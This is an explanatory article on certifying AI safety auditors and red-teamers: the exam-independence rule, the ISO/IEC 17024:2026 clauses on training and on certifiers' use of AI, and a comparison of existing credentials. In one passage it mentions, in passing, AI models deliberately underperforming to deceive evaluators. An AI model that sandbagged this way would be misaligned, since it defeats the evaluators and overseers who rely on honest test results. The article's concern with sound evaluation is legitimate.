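# Certifying AI safety auditors and evaluators: must the exam be independent of those who train them?

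## What an accredited credential is and where the independence rule comes from

Professional certification is a way to show that a person can do a particular job. A certification body tests people against a set standard of competence and grants a time-limited credential to those who meet it. Medical laboratory staff, internal auditors and restaurant food safety managers can all hold such credentials. In the United States, a certification body can seek accreditation, which is an outside check on how it works. A condition commonly attached to accreditation is that the exam must not depend on any particular course or on whoever teaches it.

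That condition matters for a small, new occupation. Evaluators test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities or behaviour; red-teamers are evaluators who do so by trying to make a model fail. AI safety auditors use stated criteria to check the safety claims and controls of developers, the companies that build such models. Many of these people learned their work at the developers they later assess. Anyone who wants to certify them has to ask whether an exam can be independent of the people who taught the candidates. The first question, though, is what the condition requires and who set it.

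### From ANSI to the certified person

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a non-profit organisation and the US member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It owns the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an accreditation body, which checks certification bodies against a standard. According to ANAB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American Society for Quality created ANAB in 1989 as the Registrar Accreditation Board, and ANSI took full control in December 2018 after a period of joint ownership. ANAB counts more than 3,000 accredited organisations in about 80 countries, including laboratories, inspection bodies and others that do not certify people.

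When a certification body applies, ANAB reviews how it governs itself, what it discloses and how fairly it treats candidates. The applicant must also show that its exams are fair, valid and reliable, which requires enough results from real test takers for statistical analysis. A new programme may apply, but it will not be accredited on the strength of its design alone.

The certification body then assesses each candidate against a certification scheme, which is the set of written rules for one credential (the job it covers, the competence required, any prerequisites, the exam), and decides whether to certify them. The certification body issues the credential and sets its price, although people ask ANAB what "ANSI certification" costs. The accreditation programme started in 2003, and ANSI reported, under the previous edition of the standard, that more than 5.2 million people held a certification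 from a body in the programme.

Each assessment in the chain comes from an outside party. *Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, a handbook from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), classifies assessments of a person by who makes them. Vijay Krishna, who heads credentialing at ANAB, wrote it with three co-authors. People who vouch for themselves are the first party, a trainer or employer who vouches for them is the second, and the certification body is the third. The handbook defines certification as third-party. By this classification, an AI developer that declares its own former red-teamers competent is a second party, however good its training.

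Accreditation is voluntary, so an AI credential without ANAB's symbol breaks no rule. The missing symbol means only that ANAB has not checked the exam. IAS also accredits bodies that certify people, under the same international standard (IAS, 2026).

### Certification and the certificate programme

ANAB also accredits certificate programmes, which resemble certifications. A certificate programme is a course with a test at the end, and the certificate shows that the person learned what the course taught. In a restaurant, the food protection manager may hold a certification while the food handlers hold certificates from a training course. Both credentials appear in ANSI's *Credentialing Programs*. According to ANAB's *Personnel Credentialing*, ANAB accredits certifications under ISO/IEC 17024 (or, for food protection managers, a standard from the Conference for Food Protection) and certificate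 programmes under ANSI/ASTM E2659.

A fuller comparison is in the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010). The Institute is a Washington organisation that accredits certification programmes in its own right, through a division called the National Commission for Certifying Agencies. It compares the two kinds of credential on twelve features, and these bear most on the exam:

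| Feature | Certification | Certificate programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the exam's content | A formal study of the job | The intended outcomes of the course |
| Basis of the pass mark | How someone with the required competence should perform | How someone who achieved the course's outcomes should perform |
| Teaching | The certifier may not be the sole provider of required training | The issuer teaches or sponsors the course |
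| Lifespan | Lapses unless the holder renews it | Generally no expiry |
| Title | "Certified XYZ Professional", with letters after the name | "Certificate in XYZ", without letters |

An expiry date does not reliably distinguish a certification from a certificate, because the issuer of a certificate may also give it an end date, according to ANSI's *ANAB Glossary for the Certificate Accreditation Program (CAP)*. However, the issuer cannot revoke a certificate, whereas a certification body can withdraw a certification from a holder who stops meeting the requirements.

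Two practice cases in the UNIDO handbook show how certification differs from similar programmes. In one, a training institute offers a programme called "Cybersecurity Expert". Applicants must be at least 18, with a degree in computer science or a related field and five years of work in information technology. They train for six months, pass a comprehensive exam and then complete further training every year to demonstrate continued competence. The programme has most of the features of a certification, but UNIDO classes it as a training programme with an assessment, outside ISO/IEC 17024. In the other case, an employment testing agency develops a test for human resources professionals in line with ISO's requirements for a certification scheme, and awards a diploma to anyone who scores 90%. This is not certification either, because the diploma has no period of validity.

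The cybersecurity case is the closer parallel for AI. By the same reasoning, a six-month red-teaming course that ended in an exam and the title "certified AI red-teamer" would be a certificate programme, even with yearly refresher training.

### Whose rule is it?

The independence condition is usually attributed to ANSI. According to a widely read encyclopedia entry on professional certification, ANSI sets two requirements for a certifying agency. The agency must deliver an assessment that is based on industry knowledge and independent of training courses and course providers. It must also grant a time-limited credential to anyone who meets the assessment's standards. The entry cites no source for attributing these requirements to ANSI.

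The Institute for Credentialing Excellence gives nearly the same test in its own name in the 2010 document. It wrote that the assessment in a certification is independent of any specific course and also "independent of any provider of classes, courses, or programs", and that the credential is time-limited. The Institute took these features from the accreditation standards of its own division. ANSI has little visible connection with the text beyond accrediting the Institute as a developer of American standards. That may be why the rule carries ANSI's name, though this is a guess.

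The Institute also went further than the two-part test. A certifier may not be the sole provider of training it requires, and it may not accredit the courses that lead to its own exam. It may still require candidates to take a course, as long as they can take it from somebody else.

Other versions of the rule are looser. Roosendaal (2018), writing as the Institute's executive director in *What's the Difference Between a Certificate and a Certification?*, said that the assessment is independent of any specific educational event, but did not mention providers. The standards organisation ASTM states only, in its E2659 standard for certificate programmes, that the certifying body does "not typically" provide the training that a certification calls for. This describes common practice, so a certifier could provide that training without breaching the standard.

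ANAB uses ISO/IEC 17024 to accredit bodies that certify AI evaluators, or anyone else outside the food-safety programme. The third edition came out in March 2026, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) confirms that ANAB accredits under that standard. The international association of accreditation bodies has set a 36-month transition, which IAS has adopted for the bodies it accredits. The standard's wording differs in an important way from the two-part test. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of the new edition, treats teaching and certifying within one organisation as a threat to impartiality that the certification body must control, but does not forbid it. ANAB likewise tells applicants that a certification body can offer training if it demonstrates "clear firewalls" between the two activities.

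A certifier might sell an optional preparatory course in red-teaming alongside its exam. Read literally, the two-part test seems to exclude this certifier, because the exam comes from a course provider. The Institute's version would allow it if the exam did not follow the course. ANAB would ask to see the firewalls between the course and the exam. Someone who judged AI credentials by the encyclopedia's wording could therefore reject a scheme that ANAB would accredit.

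### Why keep the exam apart from the course

Course providers benefit when their students pass, because high pass rates help to sell places. A provider that controls the exam can raise its pass rate without improving its teaching, by favouring questions that the course covers or by lowering the pass mark. The UNIDO handbook gives a milder warning that instructors are more likely to "teach to the test", or to try to influence its content, when one body both trains and certifies. UNIDO also lists several relevant threats to impartiality, including self-interest, the certification body's sources of revenue, and familiarity, as when an examiner's relationship with a candidate prevents objective judgement. All of these can affect honest trainers. For example, an instructor who has watched a student work hard for six months will find it difficult to fail that student.

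Even if every trainer were scrupulous, an exam built on one course would still test what that course teaches, which may not match the job. UNIDO points out that teaching staff generally write course content by themselves and may not know what a specific job requires. A certification exam has to start from what the handbook calls a job task analysis, which is a systematic list of the job's tasks and the knowledge and skills each one takes.

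The handbook's example of this is the American Society for Clinical Pathology, whose certification board has certified more than 525,000 laboratory staff. Experts first list the tasks in current practice. The board then surveys practitioners about the list, and an exam committee uses the answers to decide which tasks the exam should cover. Every question must link to an area of the resulting outline. To set the pass mark, committee members estimate how a minimally competent person would do on the questions. Teachers sit on these committees alongside laboratory staff and managers from different regions and types of workplace. An exam can therefore be independent of courses even when teachers help develop it. This is useful for a field like AI evaluation, where trainers hold much of the expertise.

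An end-of-course test, by contrast, takes its questions from the lessons. If a developer's course for evaluators covers a fixed set of tests for hacking ability but not how to tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose, a test based on that course will leave that skill out too. Someone could get full marks and still be unable to do an important part of the work, and no statistic about how well the questions match the lessons would show the gap.

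A committee with no ties to any trainer can still write an exam about the wrong things if nobody has studied the job. UNIDO lists content unrelated to the job among the threats to an exam's validity, along with leaked questions and subjective scoring. The job analysis supplies the exam's content, and independence makes it harder for a trainer to bend that content towards a syllabus. The analysis also goes out of date. UNIDO notes that where technology changes a job quickly, the interval before recertification may have to be very short, which seems likely to apply to AI evaluation.

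### An independent exam and an independent assessor

All of this concerns exam independence, which means that the exam and the decision to certify do not depend on a particular course or its provider. It differs from assessor independence, which means that the person doing an audit or evaluation has no ties to the assessed company that could bias the result.

An engineer might spend three years as a red-teamer at a developer, learn the whole trade there, then leave and pass an exam from a certification body that has no link with the developer or its courses. Her certification is sound. But if she then takes a contract to evaluate her old employer's next model while she still owns shares in the company, she lacks assessor independence, which no exam could have given her. Conversely, a man who has never dealt with any developer can assess all of them without a conflict of interest, but if his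 own instructor wrote and marked his exam, a client can learn little from his credential about his competence.

ISO/IEC 17024 deals mainly with the exam. The published third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), defines impartiality as objectivity in the certification body's activities, its certification process and the outcome. That definition does not cover a certified person's later work for clients. The credential attests to competence, which ISO defines as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. A certification scheme can include a code of conduct, which a certification body could use to make holders declare their ties to developers. The body would have to write that duty into the scheme, because making the exam independent does not create it.

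ANAB has an explicit rule on assessor independence in another area, the certification of companies' management systems, such as those for quality control. There, a person must leave at least two years between consulting for a company and assessing it. ANAB counts tailored training as consulting when a certification body gives it to a company it is certifying. A comparable rule for AI would make the engineer wait before evaluating her former employer, whatever exam she had passed.

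## What ISO/IEC 17024 requires when training and certification meet

ISO/IEC 17024 deals with training in one clause, 5.2, which is less than a page long. This clause sets out the main duties of a training company or AI developer that also wants to certify people. Its other duties come from general rules on impartiality, examiners and scheme design, which bind every certification body whether or not it teaches.

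The standard has had three editions. In *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, Anastasopoulos (2026), who works for the American accreditation body PJLA, dates the first to 2003. The second followed in 2012 and the third in March 2026. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2026) adopted the third edition without modification as *EN ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, which contains the published text of clause 5.2. That text is identical to the clause in the final draft that ISO (2025) put to a vote in November 2025.

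The definitions and clause 4.3, on impartiality, also come from CEN's text here. The rules on examiners, AI and public information come from the final draft. Those on scheme design and the decision to certify come from an earlier draft, which ISO (2025) dated 5 February 2025, so their published wording may differ a little.

### Clause 5.2, item by item

A certification body may require candidates to complete a course before it certifies them, but this must not compromise impartiality or weaken the requirements for certification. A body that let graduates of a required course skip the practical exam would presumably violate this rule.

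The certification body also may not state or imply that a particular course makes certification simpler, easier or cheaper. This rule covers courses from any provider and applies even to bodies that do no teaching. An advertisement offering a lower exam fee to graduates of one red-teaming course would break it.

The longest item concerns organisations that both teach and certify. When one legal entity does both, or when a related body does the teaching, the arrangement counts as a threat to impartiality even if nobody has yet favoured a student, and the certification body has to:

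- identify and document the threats on a continuing basis, with a written process for removing or reducing them;
- show that everything it does as a certifier is independent of the training, so as to protect confidentiality, information security and impartiality;
- avoid giving the impression that applicants gain anything by buying both services;
- refrain from making its own course, or a related body's, the only route to certification where an equivalent exists;
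- keep its personnel from examining or supervising candidates they have trained, unless it can show how it controls the conflict.

The standard does not go further towards exam independence than requiring certifiers to keep certification independent of training. This requirement covers how the certifier works and does not restrict who owns it. A training company may therefore own the exam if, for instance, its instructors cannot see live questions or influence the pass mark. The clause gives no such examples, so the certifier has to work out what independence requires.

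The rule against making a certifier's own course the only route protects candidates where an equivalent course exists, but it does not explain how to judge equivalence or who should do so. This hardly matters in an established trade with dozens of schools. In a new field, a certifier could argue that no other course has an equivalent outcome, and then make its own compulsory. A developer might make that argument about testing unreleased models, which few outsiders can practise on. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's ban on sole providers has no exception for cases where no equivalent course exists.

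### The end of the two-year bar

Much of clause 5.2 was already in the second edition, which ANSI (2012) adopted as an American standard. The few differences directly affect trainers.

| Point | 2012 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose teaching brings in the special duties | The certifier's own legal entity | The certifier's own legal entity or a related body |
| Kind of teaching | Training | Education or training |
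| The certifier's own course as the only route | Not where an equivalent exists | The same, and the rule also covers a related body's course |
| Examining one's own trainees | Not for two years, or less if the certifier shows that impartiality is safe | Not at any time, unless the certifier shows how it controls the conflict |
| Invigilating one's own trainees | No specific rule | Same rule as for examining |

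An invigilator supervises candidates during an exam without judging their competence. The 2012 version of the standard required certifiers to deal with invigilators' conflicts of interest but did not single out invigilators who had taught the candidates.

The change to the two-year bar is harder to classify as stricter or looser. Suppose an instructor finishes a class on 1 March 2027. Under the 2012 edition, she could not examine her students until the bar ended on 1 March 2029, unless the certifier showed that an earlier date would not compromise impartiality. Under the 2026 edition, she might examine them the following week if the certifier can show adequate controls, but the certifier would still have to show them in 2035. The new rule is therefore stricter for old relationships but probably looser for recent ones, because a certifier no longer has to justify shortening a fixed period.

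Anastasopoulos describes the separation of trainers from examiners as "now evidence-based, not rule-based", and says overlap is allowed if the certifier actively controls the risks. When the rule set a fixed period, an accreditor could check compliance by comparing two dates. Now the accreditor has to judge whether the controls are good enough, and two accreditors might disagree. The clause doesn't list acceptable controls, but plausible ones include a second examiner who has never met the candidate, or a recording of the practical exam that somebody else can mark again.

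The rule on examiners also applies only to exams that call for judgement, because the standard defines an examiner as someone who conducts and scores such an exam. A multiple-choice paper scored from an answer key has no examiner in this sense. The rule also doesn't stop an instructor from influencing such a paper by writing the questions.

ISO gives no reason in its foreword for dropping the two-year period. The main changes that ISO (2026) lists there are new or revised definitions, requirements on AI, and alignment with ISO's common wording for standards of this kind. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes the revision in similar terms. One possible reason is that a fixed bar would leave some candidates without an examiner in small specialisms, where the only people who can examine the subject also teach it.

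The rule on the decision to certify is stricter. In ISO's February draft, whoever makes that decision must not have trained or examined the candidate, even with good controls. This rule probably survived into the published edition, because a table in CEN's text that matches clauses to European law still groups the same clause number with the rules on training and outsourcing. A certifier could therefore let an instructor mark her own student's practical exam, under controls, but somebody else would have to decide whether to certify the student. This separation is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the second person sees only the marks, since high marks could reflect either good work or generous marking.

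### Related bodies and outside interests

The extension to related bodies matters for developers because few are likely to set up a certification body in-house. A developer would more probably fund a separate organisation, lend it staff or supply it with material. Whether the training duties then apply depends on the definition of a related body.

A body counts as related if it is linked to the certification body, for example by ownership, directors, contract, name, staff or an informal understanding, and the link gives it either a vested interest in certification decisions or the ability to influence the certification process. ISO places this definition in a note, and notes explain requirements without adding new ones.

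The 2012 edition had almost the same note, but it described a related body as linked by common ownership "and" by directors, contracts, staff or other means, where the 2026 edition has "or". Read literally, the older wording excluded any organisation that owned no part of the certifier and had no owner in common with it. A developer with no ownership link that wrote half the exam questions under contract would have fallen outside the definition. Under the 2026 wording, that developer is a related body because it has a contract and can influence the process. If it also runs a course for evaluators, the certifier takes on all five duties from clause 5.2.

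A developer whose employees apply for certification is not a related body if it has no link to the certifier, even though it would no doubt like them to pass. The general impartiality rules still require the certifier to resist commercial and financial pressure, and to address conflicts of interest that come from outside people and organisations as well as its own. If one developer paid for most of the candidates, the certifier would have to treat its dependence on that income as a possible threat to its impartiality. Under the standard, a threat can be real or perceived, but a relationship does not necessarily create one.

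These rules also apply to individuals. ISO defines personnel to include contractors, volunteers and committee members. If an engineer at a developer writes exam questions in her spare time, she is part of the certifier's personnel, and the certifier has to monitor her relationship with her employer. Under ISO's final draft, she must declare any known or potential conflict with an applicant, a candidate or someone already certified. If she has one, the certifier must act on it and record what it did. The 2012 edition gave invigilators as the example of other personnel with conflicts. The final draft adds people who develop exam content, which partly fills the gap left by the narrow definition of an examiner.

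The final draft also requires safeguards when a certification body certifies its own contractors, whereas the 2012 edition covered only employees. In a small occupation, contractors will often seek certification, because the experts who help build an exam are likely to want the credential themselves.

#### Access and the design of the scheme

A certifier may not unfairly impede applicants or restrict certification through undue financial or other conditions, such as membership of a group. ISO's February draft adds that prerequisites must align with the competence the scheme requires. Requiring applicants to have worked at one of three named developers would be hard to defend on either ground, but requiring experience in testing large AI models, wherever they gained it, would be much easier to defend.

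ISO/IEC 17024 defines fairness as an equal opportunity for success, so fairness also affects the exam. If the practical exam used one developer's internal testing software, that developer's former staff would have an advantage unrelated to their skill as evaluators. The certifier could choose tools that any candidate can obtain, or give everyone time to learn the software beforehand.

Developers may help to design the scheme. The February draft calls for subject experts and for a structure that fairly represents the parties significantly concerned "without any interest predominating". ISO lists employers, certified people, regulators, consumers and non-governmental organisations among the possible interested parties, but the standard sets no quota for each. IAS (2026), in a newsletter for certifiers, reported that certifiers often lack such a structure, especially where their own staff or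 a single interest group form the majority. A committee of eight with five members employed by developers would invite the same criticism.

The published edition drops a second safeguard of this kind. The 2012 edition required balanced involvement of interested parties in certification activities generally, and the February 2025 draft kept this requirement. The final draft and the published edition omit it from the clause on impartiality. The certifier must still ensure balance when developing or reviewing the scheme, but the impartiality clause no longer requires it in the daily running of the certification body.

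#### Borrowed facilities and results

A certifier might ask a developer to host the practical exam, since the developer has the models and the computers to run them. This would be outsourcing, so under the final draft the two would need an enforceable agreement on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The certifier would have to check that the developer was competent and conformed to the standard, monitor its work, and take full responsibility for it, and could not outsource the decision to certify.

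A developer might also offer the results of tests it has already given its own staff. The February draft lets a certifier take another organisation's work into account only if the certifier has data showing that the results are equivalent to what the scheme requires. Detailed records of a test that covered the same tasks at the same difficulty might meet that condition, but a letter from a former manager would not.

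### When the certifier uses AI

The third edition also regulates certifiers' own use of AI, for tasks such as scoring answers or watching candidates in a remote exam. A certifier that uses AI in any certification activity must document how it deals with the risks to impartiality, including bias. Clause 6.5 of the final draft adds more detailed duties:

- verify, manage and monitor the AI on a continuing basis;
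- have subject experts validate what it produces;
- make sure that personnel are competent to use and oversee it;
- provide human oversight;
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair;
- where a person communicates or interacts with the AI, disclose its use and obtain that person's acknowledgement.

The February draft would also have required certifiers to publish where and how extensively they use AI, but the final draft omits this. Read literally, the final draft might not require a certifier to tell candidates that it used a model to score their written reports after the exam, because the candidates never interacted with the model.

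Accreditors may nevertheless expect more. Anastasopoulos tells certifiers to inform candidates when they use AI, for example in automatic scoring, and rules out decisions made by AI alone. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, expects accreditors to look for disclosure wherever AI affects the process, and for oversight of any AI in a supplier's product. He runs a company that sells AI services to credentialing bodies, so he has a commercial interest in strict rules. But he reports that ANAB's transition material refers to AI in scheme development, scoring, remote supervision and the handling of complaints and appeals.

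The choice of model raises a further problem for a credential in AI evaluation. Suppose the certifier scores candidates' red-teaming reports with a model from a developer whose staff take the exam. The developer would then supply part of the marking under contract while employing some of the candidates, and could well count as a related body. The clause on AI does not mention this situation, but the certifier would still have to show that the model does not favour the developer's staff or methods. It could have human examiners mark a sample of the reports without knowing where the candidates worked.

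### What the certifier has to show

Accreditors judge all this largely from records. The certifier must publish a statement of its commitment to impartiality and document its structure. If it is a department of a larger company, the document must show who it answers to and how it relates to the rest of the company. An accreditor could then see whether the head of certification reports to the head of training.

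For a body that also teaches, the file would include its analysis of the threats, its process for dealing with them, conflict declarations, and a record of the measures taken in each case, such as replacing an examiner. The final draft also requires evidence that the certifier monitors its examiners' judgements for reliability and fairness. If an instructor examines former students, the certifier could compare the marks she gives them with the marks she gives candidates she did not teach. The standard does not require this comparison, but it would be good evidence that the controls work.

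The final draft requires the certifier to publish the scope of the certification, any prerequisites, the requirements for first certification and for renewal, and a description of the assessments. A reader could therefore find out whether a scheme requires a particular course, but the standard does not require the certifier to publish its analysis of threats.

Certifiers seem to have more trouble with the exam than with these organisational records. In a technical note on its assessments under the 2012 edition, IAS (2026) reported that the most frequent problems were in exam design and validation. Certifiers often did not calculate how difficult each question was, or whether stronger candidates did better on it than weaker ones. They could not always trace questions and scores back to the job analysis. This matters for independence as well as quality, because if nobody can trace the questions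 to the job, an accreditor can hardly tell whether they came from the job or from the certifier's own course.

According to PJLA (2026), assessments for the new edition may include interviews, examination reviews, statistical evaluation and samples of certification records in addition to document review, and assessors may watch the certifier at work. PJLA requires certifiers to sign a declaration that they conform and can prove it. A false declaration breaches the conditions of accreditation and can lead to suspension.

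Suspension of accreditation immediately restricts a certification body's work. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, suspended a certification body's accreditation over what the body called "verification matters". During the suspension, the body could not issue accredited certificates and put its certification decisions on hold, according to TWI Certification's *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026). UKAS restored the accreditation on 21 August (TWI Certification, *Important*, 2026). Neither notice mentions a conflict with training, so the case illustrates the sanction but not the training rule.

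### Transition deadlines

The 2012 edition is still in use during the 36-month transition set by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, the international body that coordinates accreditors. Each accreditor sets its own intermediate dates within that period. Global Accreditation Cooperation took over this coordinating work from two older associations on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. The 2012 edition also had a three-year transition, according to IAF's *Transition Period for ISO/IEC 17024* (2012).

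| Accreditor | New applicants | Bodies already accredited | End of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS | 2026 edition only, since 1 September 2026 | Choice of edition for assessments until 31 December 2026 | 27 March 2029 |
| PJLA | 2026 edition since 1 September 2026; 2012 edition until 31 December 2027 | Self-declaration by 31 March 2028; assessment by 31 December 2028 | 31 March 2029 |
| ANAB, as reported by Melconian | Ask ANAB about timing | Self-attestation by 1 October 2027; assessments from October 2027 to September 2028 | 31 March 2029 |

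ANAB's first deadline, for self-attestation, is uncertain. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Workshop* gives 1 October 2026, a year earlier than Melconian does. The later date fits better with assessments that begin in October 2027, so the earlier one may be a mistake, but an accredited body should confirm the deadline with ANAB.

IAS will suspend a body that has not moved to the new edition by the final deadline, and will cancel its accreditation if the body cannot get the suspension lifted within six months. PJLA will withdraw the accreditation of bodies that choose not to move to it.

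Until March 2029, the rule on examining one's own trainees depends on which edition a certifier is accredited under. The 2012 edition requires it to observe the two-year bar or justify a shorter interval, while the 2026 edition requires it to show its controls. Anyone comparing two credentials before then should ask which edition each certifier works under. A new AI certifier that applied to IAS today would come under the 2026 edition.

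### How far the rule falls short of the two-part test

Under the two-part test for credentials, a credential should be time-limited and open to anyone who meets the assessment's standards. ISO/IEC 17024 comes close to meeting this test. The February draft requires every certificate to carry an expiry date, and the published rule on access bars certifiers from unfairly excluding applicants. However, a candidate who passes the exam may still have to meet prerequisites.

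The standard's rules on courses are also nearly as demanding as the test's. Under the February draft, certifiers confirm the exam's content through a job analysis, and clause 5.2 requires a certifier to keep its processes independent of any training that it or a related body offers. An exam that merely followed the certifier's own syllabus should fail both requirements.

The standard places much weaker limits on course providers. A provider may own the certification body and teach the candidates. The instructor may also mark the exam if the certifier can show how it controls the conflict. The provider may make its own course compulsory for as long as no equivalent exists. The standard flatly prohibits the individual trainer only from making the decision to certify. The rest depends on the certifier's controls and how closely the accreditor examines them.

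In one respect the standard covers more than the test, which mentions only courses and their providers. A developer that trains its evaluators on the job and has never sold a course is not obviously a course provider. But if its engineers write the exam questions or its models mark the answers, the rules on related bodies and conflicts of interest still apply to the certifier. The bar on examiners testing people they have trained is also not limited to formal courses, so it could cover a senior red-teamer who spent a year supervising the candidate at work.

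## The AI audit and red-teaming credentials that already exist

At least eight organisations offer credentials to people who audit AI systems, oversee a company's use of them or attack them to find weaknesses. Only one of these credentials has a documented accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, and its exam covers how companies manage AI, not what AI models can do.

Two of the eight credentials are for lead auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and risk procedures that a company uses to govern its AI. A lead auditor heads a team that checks this system against the standard. TRECCERT offers one of the credentials, the *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor certification*, for €519. PECB offers the other and sets out the rules in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*. Both organisations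 are certification bodies, and PECB also writes training courses.

ISACA, an association that certifies auditors of computer systems, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) to people who already hold an audit qualification (ISACA, *How to get AAIA certified*). The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*, a course description from the training company Digicomp. In March 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals launched the exam for its AI Governance Professional certification, which covers overseeing AI inside an organisation rather than auditing it (IAPP, 2024). That exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and also lasts two and a half hours (QA, *Complete guide to the AI Governance Professional certification*).

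The engineering association IEEE certifies people in CertifAIEd, its own method for assessing the ethics of AI systems. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for AI systems and certifies auditors who apply them.

The remaining two credentials come from cybersecurity. OffSec sells a course in attacking AI systems that leads to the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI+) credential. Its competitor is EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*. Candidates can apply to take the COASP beta exam, which has 70 questions. *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)*, a comparison by the training company Securium Academy, lists these as 65 multiple-choice questions and five hands-on labs.

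All eight of these issuers run their own exams and also offer training or design courses for partners to teach, so they all face the conflict that clause 5.2 requires certifiers to control. They differ in whether a candidate can skip the issuer's course and what the candidate loses by skipping it.

| Credential | Who teaches | Is the issuer's course compulsory? | Exam | Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 |
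|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRECCERT, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Partners | No | 150 multiple-choice questions, closed book | Yes, from ANAB |
| PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Partners, using PECB's course | No | 80 multiple-choice questions, open book | PECB has three accreditors, but its handbook does not list the credentials they cover |
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | ISACA and others | No | 90 multiple-choice questions | None stated |
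| IAPP, AI Governance Professional | IAPP and others | No | 100 multiple-choice questions | Not on IAPP's list |
| IEEE, CertifAIEd Professional | IEEE (self-study) or its training partners | Yes | Exam on IEEE's method | None stated |
| ForHumanity, Certified Auditor | ForHumanity | Yes | Series of exams on its criteria | None stated |
| OffSec, AI Red Teamer (OSAI+) | OffSec | Candidates must buy it | 24-hour practical | None stated |
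| EC-Council, COASP | EC-Council and partners | Only without two years' work in security | Multiple choice and labs | Not on ANAB's certificate |

### Courses that candidates cannot avoid

OffSec, IEEE and ForHumanity all tie the credential to their own teaching, and none of them mentions accepting another provider's course instead.

OffSec ties its exam to its training mainly by selling them together, at prices starting from $1,749. It says the only exam it sells separately is the one for OSCP+, its penetration-testing credential. A red-teamer with five years' experience would therefore have to pay for 50 to 100 hours of lessons that she may not need. She might not have to sit through them, because OffSec lets students book the exam once their access to the course begins.

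Other companies also teach people to attack AI systems. To keep its own course as the only route under clause 5.2, OffSec would have to explain why none of their courses is equivalent. It would probably find it easier to sell the exam separately, as it already does for OSCP+. OffSec says the OSCP+ exam has the same content whether or not the candidate has bought the training.

An OffSec employee watches each candidate during the OffSec exam, and the 2026 edition of the standard requires controls when people invigilate candidates they have trained. The conflict is probably small, since the course is self-paced and the employee may never have met the candidate. According to OffSec, candidates who pass earn both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which expires after three years unless the holder keeps it current. Only OSAI+ could meet the standard's requirement for an expiry date.

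IEEE requires candidates to have worked with AI for at least a year and to pay for both a course and an exam. The self-study course and exam together cost $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for everyone else. Training partners set their own prices for live teaching. Candidates can choose who teaches them, but even someone who studied AI ethics at a university has to pay for the IEEE course.

IEEE could defend its compulsory course on the grounds that the exam covers IEEE's own framework, which few others teach, so there may be no equivalent course. By the same argument, any organisation that invents a method and certifies people in it could require its own course almost indefinitely.

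To advance to IEEE's Lead Assessor credential, people take a hands-on class on scoping an assessment, running workshops and writing the final report, which IEEE calls a "Case for Ethics". IEEE says that in an earlier version of the programme, candidates for Authorized Assessor also submitted a "case for competence" to a review panel after finishing the training and passing the exam. Such a panel can consider work done outside the course, but candidates still have to take the course first.

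ForHumanity controls even more of the process. It writes the criteria, teaches them and examines people on them, and every certified auditor must take its Foundations course. According to *ForHumanity launches in Canada to meet the challenges of equity and ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, the training is free, so ForHumanity lacks a commercial school's incentive to use high pass rates to attract students. The exam can still follow the syllabus too closely. ForHumanity's course on the EU AI Act, for instance, covers every audit criterion it has written for that law.

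One of ForHumanity's credentials looks more like a certificate than a certification. ForHumanity teaches a five-week course on software that employers use to make decisions about job applicants and staff. People who already hold its auditor credential in general AI governance or the EU AI Act receive a further auditor credential "upon successful completion of the course". Even if completion includes a test, the further credential depends on finishing a particular course, and the Institute for Credentialing Excellence describes certificate programmes in the same way.

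### Optional courses that still help

PECB does not require candidates for the lead auditor exam to take its course, but it tells them that attending "can significantly increase their chances of successfully passing". Clause 5.2 forbids a certifier to state or imply that a particular course makes certification easier. PECB could reply that study helps with any exam, but the sentence is about PECB's own course, so an accreditor could reasonably ask PECB to remove it.

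PECB lets exam candidates consult the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, a dictionary, the course materials and their own course notes. Read literally, these rules leave a self-taught candidate with only the standard and the dictionary. If two people know the subject equally well, the one who took the course can look up more of the answers. This conflicts with the idea of fairness in ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. PECB could fix it by giving everyone the same reference material or by making the exam closed-book.

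PECB also writes that its certifications attest to knowledge and skills "gained through our training courses". IAS, one of PECB's accreditors, instead describes certification in *Personnel Certification Bodies* as confirming competence that a person already has, and contrasts it with a training certificate. PECB's sentence may be careless marketing, since its own rules admit people who never took the course.

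A candidate who doesn't take a partner's course pays $1,000 for the exam and $500 to apply for certification. The course fee covers the exam, one retake, the application and the first year's maintenance. The handbook doesn't give the price of the course, so it isn't clear which route costs less. A partner that advertised its course as the cheaper way to become certified would break the rule in clause 5.2.

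PECB is more open than OffSec or IEEE in that it will consider exams and certifications from other accredited bodies as equivalent to its own.

TRECCERT's *Candidate Handbook* (2026) requires lead auditor candidates to take a closed-book exam, which avoids the problem with course notes. A live proctor watches them online, and they need 60% to pass. They can prepare however they like, but TRECCERT has designed a course for the credential, described in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*, and sells a practice exam for €29. Clause 5.2 therefore still applies, and TRECCERT must keep the people who write the course from using or revealing live exam questions.

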